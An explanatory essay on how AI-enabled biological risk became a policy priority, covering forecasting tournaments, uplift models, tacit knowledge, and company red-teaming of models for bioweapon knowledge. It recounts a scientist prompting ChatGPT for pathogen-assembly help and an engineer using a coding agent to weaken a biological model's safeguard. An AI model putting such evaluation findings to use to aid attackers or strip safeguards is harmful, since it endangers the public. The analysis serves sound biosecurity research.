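Longtermists had worried about engineered pandemics all along. If most of the early movers already belonged to their community, its agenda widened because some of its biosecurity researchers began to work on AI, rather than because outsiders brought a new danger. This helps to explain the speed of the change. Sandbrink's paper, Esvelt's exercise and both spring gifts to RAND came within about seven months of ChatGPT's release. People who first had to find each other, and then a funder, probably could not have moved so fast.

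Contact between biosecurity and AI researchers does not alone explain when AI-enabled biological risk became prominent. The Future of Humanity Institute had researchers in both fields by 2017, and Open Philanthropy was funding both before 2020. If contact had been enough, the topic should have become prominent several years earlier. Ord, who knew both subjects and many of the people, still estimated the two risks separately in 2020. The network was ready to respond, but whatever prompted it to do so probably came from outside.

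How the experts came to their view also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Agreement among ten specialists would be strong evidence that the danger is real if they had reached their views separately, but weaker if they had shared a fellowship, an employer and a funder, because the same thing could have misled them all, even if each was honest and competent. The signatories of NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025), on biosecurity risks where AI and the life sciences overlap, include people of both kinds. Millett, Nelson and Sandbrink had all worked at FHI, and Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee. But Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, was working on biodefence long before this community existed, and other signatories came from research bodies in India, Nigeria and South Korea.

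More people have since come from government. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to COVID-19, and Beth Cameron, who led its office for pandemic preparedness and had earlier run NTI's biological programme, contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The report covers general-purpose AI models and biological AI tools in separate sections, as Sandbrink's paper did. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, October 2026) called for clear triggers for action on AI before a crisis, because voluntary safeguards were not enough. These former officials built their reputations in public health and national security, so their concern is more independent than that of FHI's alumni, but they published their warnings three years after the subject reached the Senate.

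Coefficient Giving is still recruiting people into biosecurity. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) projected more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year and listed tests of AI models and safeguards against their misuse among the priorities. It also offered separate funding to individuals who wanted to move into biosecurity, and suggested a university fellowship to attract computational biologists. Some biologists may therefore first become connected to longtermism when they enter the field.

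## Whether the COVID-19 pandemic made AI biological risk a priority

The COVID-19 pandemic might have brought AI and biosecurity together, but it began three years before AI-enabled biological risk became prominent. If the pandemic explains the change, it must have acted slowly, and it could have done so in several ways.

The COVID-19 pandemic may have made mass death from disease easier to imagine. It may also have led to funding for offices and training for people who later turned to AI. The dispute over whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan made laboratory risk a political issue, which could have made officials more willing to believe that AI might help someone produce a pathogen.

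These effects should have left different evidence. Vivid memories of the pandemic should have raised people's estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe, most of all while the deaths were recent. If money and staff mattered most, the people warning about AI should hold jobs that pandemic spending paid for, and they should have been hired before they gave the warnings. If the origin dispute mattered most, the politicians surest of a laboratory leak should also be the most worried about AI-enabled biological risk.

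### Forecasts from the summer before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, more than two years into the pandemic, and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This timing makes it a good test of how the pandemic alone affected people's fears. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued over their forecasts in teams, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

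The tournament covered three human-made risks: AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants thought biology the least likely of them to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The organisers feared that written arguments about the worst pathogens might themselves be dangerous, so they asked about these outcomes in separate surveys, without discussion. The final survey gave these median forecasts for the period to 2100:

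| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The low ranking of biology is clearest among the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. It is less clear among specialists, since the biological risk experts' 1% is higher than the 0.55% that domain experts gave for nuclear war. Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through effective altruist channels and expected this group to worry more about extinction than most people in biosecurity.

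People who had just lived through a pandemic therefore ranked biology last, which does not fit well with the idea that vivid memories drove concern. Some may even have found the experience reassuring. Several teams calculated from history that a natural pathogen had a 20% to 24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people, far more than COVID-19 killed) within some five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, and the biological risk experts' was 8.14%. Participants who went below the historical rate most often cited advances in medicine, and one team cited faster vaccine development, which it could well have learned from COVID-19.

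COVID-19 is also a poor model for the danger that AI safety researchers came to fear. Nobody has shown that the virus was designed as a weapon, so remembering it should mostly make people fear natural outbreaks or accidents. The biological risk experts thought extinction was 100 times more likely from an engineered pathogen than from a natural one, but Ord had already suggested an even larger gap in a book published as the pandemic began. Two and a half years later, the experts put the risk from engineered pathogens at about a third of his 1 in 30, although his estimate covered any existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

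No one had asked the same people the same questions in an earlier tournament, so their estimates could have been lower still in 2019. The choice of questions can be judged without that comparison. The organisers set 14 questions on biology, with subjects as varied as malaria deaths and assassination with biological weapons, and none was about AI. AI comes up only when Williams tries to explain why the experts gave high overall estimates but modest ones for particular kinds of attack. Williams suggests they may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen by itself, which would be the older fear of AI takeover rather than a fear of misuse.

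The participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with four later results, including a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. People who expected AI to improve slowly had little reason to connect it with pandemics, even after COVID-19. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to views about long-term risk, so their mistake does not show that their estimates for biology were too low.

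A survey could test the link directly by asking people how the pandemic affected them and how much they fear AI-made pathogens. A count of news articles that mention both subjects, before and after ChatGPT, could also do so, but no such survey or count has turned up. A survey would need careful wording, because the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the tournament's organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

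### Pandemic offices and the people who worked in them

The pandemic did create jobs in government. Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy with up to 25 staff, according to STAT's *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023). The American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* reports that the office opened in August 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, and took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams. By then, Sandbrink, Esvelt and Amodei had all warned about AI and biology.

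The new office therefore could not have started the concern, but it could have helped the government respond. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists at least eleven official documents relevant to AI and biosecurity from October 2023 to July 2024. Governments could hardly have produced so many without people who already understood the subject, though the list doesn't show how many of those people got their jobs because of COVID-19.

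Raj Panjabi is one pandemic official who turned to AI. In 2023, when he was the White House's top biosecurity official, he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. The team then compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found nothing unusual.

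In October 2026 he proposed the same method for AI: agree on an observable trigger in advance, and pair it with an action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
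| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and remotely operated "cloud" laboratories, and of benchtop DNA synthesizers |

The comparison with bird flu is useful but imperfect, because hospitals were already collecting the data that would have shown H5N1 spreading, whereas nobody routinely collects data on what untrained people manage to do with AI. Two of Panjabi's actions, independent tests and tracing tools, would have to come before a trigger because they are also ways of finding out whether one has occurred. Without the tests, a company might be the only one to know that its model could replace an expert's judgement, and without the tools, a supplier might not recognise an AI-generated sequence.

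Panjabi's career fits the idea that pandemic work prepared people to take up AI, because that work gave him a method and the standing to recommend it. But news about AI prompted his article. Three days before it appeared, President Trump and the heads of some of the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Panjabi objected that the accord left companies to decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. He also cited Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse, one of which involved research on how H5N1 adapts to mammals.

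The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, who built a large readership by explaining COVID-19, wrote about AI and biosecurity in September 2026 after a week of alarming statements from AI researchers and executives. In the article, which Portside reprinted as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Jetelina asks whether the alarm is accurate, a sales pitch or a distraction, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in between. Like Panjabi, Jetelina joined a discussion already under way. Their experience of pandemics helps explain why people listened to them in 2026, but it hardly explains why the discussion began in 2023.

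### The dispute over the virus's origin

By 2022, the dispute over COVID-19's origin had affected how people asked about biological risk. One of the tournament's questions concerned pathogens that escape from laboratories. Because people may never agree whether a case like COVID-19 was an escape, the organisers planned to have experts estimate the probability and count a 30% chance as 0.3 of an event. Both the biological risk experts and the superforecasters took laboratory accidents seriously without any prompting about AI. The biological risk experts expected 0.5 escapes by 2050 that would each kill more than 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected 0.68.

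The Trump administration has embraced the theory that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens to study how they might become more dangerous. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. Advarra, a company that reviews research ethics, still cited the order when it discussed AI and biosecurity. The White House chose Gerald Parker for its senior biosecurity post. CBS News reported that he had recently headed the board that advises on research that could create riskier pathogens.

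The Trump administration's record suggests that its concern about laboratories did not lead to concern about AI's use in biology. In 2025 it revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for stronger biological safeguards, and ordered a new version of the rules on screening DNA purchases, due by August 2025. A year after that deadline the new rules had not appeared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. A White House official replied that the earlier policy was inadequate and that work on a stronger one had been under way for more than a year.

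The two worries also concern different people, since one is about trained scientists who have an accident and the other is about untrained people who mean harm. They overlap when someone asks a model for help with gain-of-function work, as in two of the cases Anthropic disclosed. Commentators also link them, as in a column in The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, that goes almost directly from a leak in Wuhan to AI-made weapons. The lab-leak theory may therefore have helped make the AI danger believable to some conservatives, but the column can't show how many people the argument persuaded.

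### The cuts of 2025 and the rebuilding of 2026

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing anonymous former officials, reported that the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The temporary replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The last staff of the pandemic office had left by the end of June 2025, although, as Think Global Health pointed out, the law requires the White House to maintain it. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) reported that infectious disease experts had been relieved at Parker's selection, but he resigned that July.

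AI companies became more worried in the same months. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to the level of biological ability at which it would expect a significant increase in the risk of severe harm, and in July it invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss biological defence. The companies' concern about AI grew as pandemic offices emptied, which suggests that those offices had not been sustaining it.

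The 2026 rebuilding is harder to interpret because new outbreaks and new AI models appeared at the same time. The White House revived the pandemic office as Ebola spread in Africa that spring. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* also lists a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and a parasite on lettuce, any of which could have embarrassed a government without a pandemic staff. The office had 15 employees in 2024 but reopened with one health official and a biosecurity specialist.

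Such reversals predate the worry about AI. The National Security Council's biosecurity directorate closed during Trump's first term and reopened under Biden, according to News Times (2026). Outbreaks alone could explain another reversal, without any concern about AI.

Concern about AI probably explains other parts of the rebuilding. OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House began a new initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The administration had become more willing to oversee AI that spring, after new models proved able to break into computer networks. In this case, fear of hacking seems to have made officials more receptive to warnings about biological risks, and COVID-19 seems to have played little part.

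By 2026, people were also using AI to justify older kinds of biodefence. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that treats public health preparedness as a way to deter attacks, on the grounds that an attacker gains less from releasing a pathogen if the target can contain it quickly. This makes hospitals and disease monitoring part of the response to AI-enabled biological risk, and lets their supporters appeal to officials who have lost interest in pandemics.

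In Washington, at least, concern about AI probably did more to sustain biodefence in 2026 than the other way round. But it had not yet brought much money for biodefence. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, and the administration has proposed further cuts.

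## Uplift, barriers and tacit knowledge as measures of AI risk

Two of Panjabi's three triggers for action depend on knowing how far AI can make up for a person's lack of training. Biosecurity researchers gave the AI safety field a way to study this, which is to divide an attack into steps, then ask which steps stop most people and whether AI makes those steps easier.

### Uplift as a comparison

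Uplift compares AI with the next best resource, usually the internet, so a chatbot that correctly explains a textbook page gives no uplift to somebody who would have found the page anyway. Marking a model's answers is therefore not enough to measure uplift, because researchers also need to see how people do without the model. The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made this comparison by giving some novices ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others only the internet, for the same laboratory procedure.

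What the person already has also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates "generative" uplift, where the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it improves a plan the person has already written. The framework counts uplift as material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Companies have not always said how large that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a threshold based on "material uplift" for not defining the amount.

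Some researchers would drop the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word presupposes an improvement, which can bias how people design and report a study, and that it can mean either a dangerous gain or any gain at all. The paper recommends naming the AI system, outcome, population and comparison each time.

Even a well-defined result can mislead, because a ratio and a difference may give opposite impressions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines an AI that raises the share of science graduates who could make a known virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the share of biologists with a laboratory PhD who could do so from 20% to 40%. The graduates gain far more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold), but the PhDs gain more by difference (20 percentage points against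 10). The number of additional people who could make the virus also depends on the size of each group. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 such PhDs and 20 million such graduates have enough money to try, so this AI would add about 30,000 capable PhDs and 2 million capable graduates.

Risk also depends on who gets the uplift, not only on how many people do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more when users have specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. Insiders are a separate problem because they can get around the checks that stop everyone else. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

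### An attack as a chain of steps

A barrier is a step or resource whose lack stops most would-be attackers. Since a human attacker's plan works only if every step does, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a person completes a step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success.

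The numbers in this table are invented, and the steps are deliberately unnamed.

| Case | Five steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75% |
| AI raises the third step to 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.25% |
| Same AI, but the fourth step is nearly impossible | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.045% |
| Same AI, and the fourth step has another route with a 0.4 chance | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.406 × 0.5 | 1.8% |

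Tripling the chance of success at one step triples the overall chance, whatever the chances at the other steps. But when the fourth step is nearly impossible, the overall chance rises only from 0.015% to 0.045%, a gain of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in the other case. Both gains could accurately be reported as threefold uplift.

The last row shows how a barrier can fail when a person can complete a step by either of two independent routes. The chance of completing the step is one minus the chance that both routes fail, or 1 − (0.99 × 0.6) = 0.406. A barrier protects only if it blocks every practical route, so anyone who points to one impassable obstacle also has to show that there is no way around it.

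Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step is valid only if each one assumes success at the earlier steps. Righetti borrows an example from surgery, a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of error at each. Treating the steps as independent gives a 0.97^14, or 65%, chance of success. This is too low if surgeons differ in skill, because one who has succeeded at ten steps is probably a good surgeon and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh. Likewise, the few novices who could do the laboratory work are probably unusually able or determined, and will do better than average at the steps that follow.

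Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred to compare barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, because they thought each barrier today stops some attempts but not all, and that removing one would not make success certain. Under this model, AI is most worrying when it weakens several barriers at once, because the effects multiply.

### Righetti's estimate for lone attackers

Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, and previously worked at Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. He therefore comes from the community that already funded and studied both subjects. His model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by lone attackers, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed now, which leaves AI more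 room to make a difference. He regards the result as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk because it leaves out larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person.

The model multiplies six numbers: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical AI that coaches people in the laboratory and in planning. To qualify, the AI would have to raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months, and help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the world with that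 AI.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success against real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, Righetti assumes a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. He estimates that the number of people able to make a known virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure for the value of a statistical life.

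These results come from 100,000 simulations in which every input varies. The 90% ranges for annual risk are wide: 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The published figure of 2,000 deaths is lower than the 3,750 given by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million, because 2,000 is the median of the simulations and 2.5 million is an average raised by a few enormous epidemics.

### The inputs that matter most

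Multiplying the central values by hand gives an annual risk of 0.16% without the AI and 1.1% with it, close to the published figures. If the AI's only effect is to raise the graduates' laboratory success rate to 11%, the risk is about 0.47%. If it also raises the laboratory success rates of PhDs and everyone else, the risk is 0.69%. The rest, nearly half of the total increase, comes from the assumption that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try once they know that AI improves their chances.

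That assumption is reasonable, but no trial of an AI model can test it. The evidence on intent is also the weakest in the risk model. Righetti found 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024 in a database, and compared the likely rate of attempts with rarer kinds of violence, such as plots to assassinate US presidents. Public records may miss most cases. For one toxin, they suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told him that more than ten people actually had the intent. An error that large in the rate of attempts would be much greater than any plausible error in a laboratory trial.

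Skill and intent also amplify each other's effect on expected deaths. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, and when he raised only their rate of attempts to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both raised expected deaths above 100,000.

In his estimate for the planning coach, Righetti did not change the chance of overcoming real-world obstacles, because he thought the AI's help would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the people who now got that far. His main calculation sets this chance at 26% for people without PhDs, but his discussion of the evidence argues for 50%, which would put the risk with the AI at about 2%.

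People's willingness to persist limits the effect of AI, and the six numbers do not reflect this. Righetti estimates that of people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would last three months and only 8% a year. In a survey, experts and superforecasters gave graduates a median 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months and 7% after twelve, so most of the expected successes would come from the people who persist longest. AI would therefore add little to the total unless it helped ordinary novices succeed before they gave up.

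Expected deaths also depend on how many people each epidemic kills. In another scenario, AI also helps to discover a more dangerous virus. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes that an epidemic would then kill 10 million people on average.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their combined medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. The experts alone estimated a smaller effect from AI. Their median rose from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths, an increase of 2,000 compared with Righetti's 12,000, though their uncertainty was far larger than that gap. All of them had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates towards his.

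Anterola and colleagues applied a similar model to biology in 2026 and concluded that the public evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold. Righetti accepts that much of the evidence is weak but thinks that companies and governments will have to decide anyway, and should state their assumptions when they do. His 1.0% estimate is conditional on an AI having specified abilities. Without the assumption that AI would make more people want to attack, and with the rest of his model unchanged, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7%.

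### Tacit knowledge

Novices in this model are unlikely to succeed in the laboratory, largely because they lack tacit knowledge, the practised skill that instructions do not fully convey. MITRE (2024), an American nonprofit that does research for the government, defines it as hands-on, process-based and experiential knowledge, and expects the lack of it to be one of the things that hinder most people who try to turn an AI's biological ideas into something real.

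Tacit knowledge includes manual skill, such as handling a pipette properly, which can take weeks to learn. It also includes the judgement to work out why an experiment has failed and what to change, and know-how that circulates within a research community but never appears in print, perhaps because everyone in the field takes it for granted. A language model could plausibly help with some of these more than others. Unprinted know-how may be scattered through obscure sources that a model has read, and a model can suggest reasons for a failed experiment, but people still have to learn manual skills through practice.

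OpenAI's tests show how hard it is to measure tacit knowledge with written questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultants at Gryphon Scientific. It distinguishes "tacit knowledge" questions, whose answers require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, from "troubleshooting" questions, whose answers only people who have tried the procedure should know. Neither kind tests manual skill, and knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice answer is not tacit in the strict sense, because it has been written down. A high score shows that the information was less obscure than the experts thought, or that the model can infer what they know, but it does not show that a novice using the model could do the work.

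AI may also be able to put some tacit knowledge into writing. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into written steps for beginners, even where the experts struggle to explain those decisions. Biosecurity experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge AI can replace in a laboratory.

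This is why the 2025 pilot study separates knowledge-based uplift, which researchers can measure with written plans and questions, from "real uplift", which they can measure only by watching people do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers tasks done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and warns that written tests may overstate how much a model helps there. AI could raise the probability of success at several steps in the chain to nearly one while barely changing it at the step that requires practised manual skill.

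### Language models, design tools and the agents that join them

In his 2023 paper, Sandbrink distinguished the danger that language models could help people who lack a skill from the danger that design tools could help sophisticated attackers. He expected language models to help novices more once the models became laboratory assistants that could handle images as well as text. He thought design tools might allow attackers to create pathogens substantially worse than any seen so far. Biosecurity researchers came to say that language models "raise the floor" and design tools "raise the ceiling".

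Raising the floor makes harm more likely by giving more people a realistic chance of completing the steps, whereas raising the ceiling increases the harm that follows if somebody does. The two also need different remedies. A company can have its chatbot refuse to coach a novice, but that does little about a specialist who runs a design tool on a private computer. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued that such tools had received less attention than chatbots, although some could pose major risks of their own, and that they would probably need separate policies.

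A US National Academies report, cited in a University of Cambridge article, judged that current design tools could help to design toxins and other single molecules but could not yet modify or create a pathogen. The Stanford team's synthetic virus of August 2026 suggests that this limit is shifting. The report also warned that more advanced tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into something physical, and that warning has held up better.

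Sandbrink expected the two kinds of system to converge, which could make the worst capabilities widely accessible. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (April 2026), argued that this convergence had begun. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs to complete long tasks. It can raise the floor by operating a design tool for someone who doesn't know how, and raise the ceiling by helping an expert test far more designs. Agents might also help people remove a tool's safeguards or build new tools.

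To illustrate the danger to safeguards, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safety precaution in a published biological model over a weekend. The three judged that the result posed little risk because other public models were already more capable. The demonstration is suggestive evidence at most. It had no comparison group, its only participant had years of relevant technical skill, and the model's improvement on data it had not seen was not statistically significant.

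Righetti and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their argument. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could now cost as little as $50,000. The data behind it took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. If a harmful tool needs data that nobody has gathered, help with coding does not remove that obstacle. They therefore want tighter control of the most dangerous datasets, as well as mandatory screening of DNA orders.

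*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, gives a similar account. It keeps the floor and the ceiling as headings but discusses agents under both. A developer can no longer assume that testing its chatbot with novices covers the risk, because an expert may be using the same model to run a biological design tool.

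### Pannu's list of dangerous capabilities

Righetti's model says little about which abilities to look for in a design tool. Biologists already had a list for their own research. "Dual-use" research is work that can do both good and harm, and US policy had long picked out categories of it that need extra care. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Jassi Pannu, the physician who had been a biosecurity fellow in 2022, and colleagues including Tom Inglesby adapted those categories to AI. They cover abilities that would help someone to:

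- make a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- defeat immunity or a vaccine
- make a pathogen or toxin resist treatment or escape detection
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which species or tissues it infects
- make a population more susceptible to it
- re-create a pathogen that has died out or been eradicated

Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluators to test for these abilities instead of asking about particular pathogens. A list of pathogens makes rules easy to follow and remains useful for controlling physical samples, but it misses new combinations and may give false reassurance. They also objected to asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". The question is vague and hard to apply to anything but a language model, and it leaves out accidents, which can also start a pandemic.

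They would test first for whatever could cause a pandemic, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading while a toxin harms only those exposed to it. Ordinary laboratory safety gives more attention to common, smaller accidents. The focus on pandemics also makes the list attractive to people who worry about human extinction, although the categories come from biologists and policymakers who were regulating laboratories well before language models existed.

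Six of the seven categories concern the ceiling, since they describe what a pathogen or toxin could do to people. The seventh, re-creating a lost pathogen, mainly concerns the floor, and Pannu and colleagues include step-by-step help with laboratory work in it. A company could therefore test thoroughly whether a chatbot can coach novices and learn almost nothing about the other six categories.

Most of these abilities were still prospective. The 2025 version of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu and colleagues, reports that scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of its examples, which concerned immunity. Testing for the others is difficult because the sure way to find out whether an AI-designed pathogen has a predicted trait is to make it, which risks the accident that the test is meant to prevent. The US government has asked researchers to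 develop harmless substitutes for such tests.

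## How AI companies took on biosecurity experts and wrote biological risk into their rules

Someone at an AI company first had to decide to check whether a model had the abilities on Pannu's list or could coach a novice. Anthropic made that decision within about three months of ChatGPT's release and looked for biologists to help.

### Anthropic made the first approach

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, chaired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risk. In his *Written Statement* to a Senate forum on AI in December 2023, Casagrande (2023) said that Anthropic had originally approached Gryphon, and that his firm had worked with developers of language models since February. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, fits these dates. The company reported that it had spent more than 150 hours over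 the previous six months testing its model with leading biosecurity experts. It did not name them, but they probably included Gryphon's staff.

Anthropic was already worried enough to seek out biosecurity specialists before it released Claude to the public, which counts against the simple view that the specialists put their subject on the companies' agenda. Its chief executive may not have needed an outsider to raise the matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist and working on AI's risks from 2016.

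In July 2023, Anthropic gave fairly general reasons for its work on biological risk. It said that AI researchers had expected for some time that models might gain abilities that matter to national security, and that governments already knew biosecurity. The company called biology a "test project" for a method it meant to repeat on other subjects. It did not say that an alarming answer from a model had prompted the work, though it could have seen some in private. It is less clear who made the first approach at OpenAI.

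The experts also warned officials directly. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that he put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. *How to solve AI biosecurity* says the colleague was Casagrande and the visit took place that spring. So the warning came before Anthropic published anything about its tests, but after it had approached Gryphon.

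### What the testers did

Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need at every stage, from choosing an agent to using it. They asked the models each question at least ten times, because a language model's answers can vary. The models answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

Those two results have very different implications for a novice. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 30% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries at the same question is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. But someone who needs correct answers to ten different questions, and takes the first answer each time, has a 0.3^10 chance of getting them all, about six in a million. At 90% accuracy, that chance is 35%. An expert can throw out the bad answers, and so gets more from an unreliable model than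 a novice does.

Gryphon also worked with developers to test versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, in an experiment with more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and one a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker.

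Casagrande's forecast rested on measurements, but Gryphon had measured the quality of written answers over a fairly short period. Casagrande himself considered it a major shortcoming that nobody had run a large enough comparison of people with and without access to a model. The RAND experiment that his group helped with used only a few teams.

Anthropic's conclusions were similar but more cautious about timing. Its models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas studied, and larger models did better. The company thought the models' advantage over the internet alone was probably small but growing fast, and could become a real danger in two to three years. The tests also led to safeguards. Anthropic reported that changes to training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the many accurate pieces of information an attacker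 would need.

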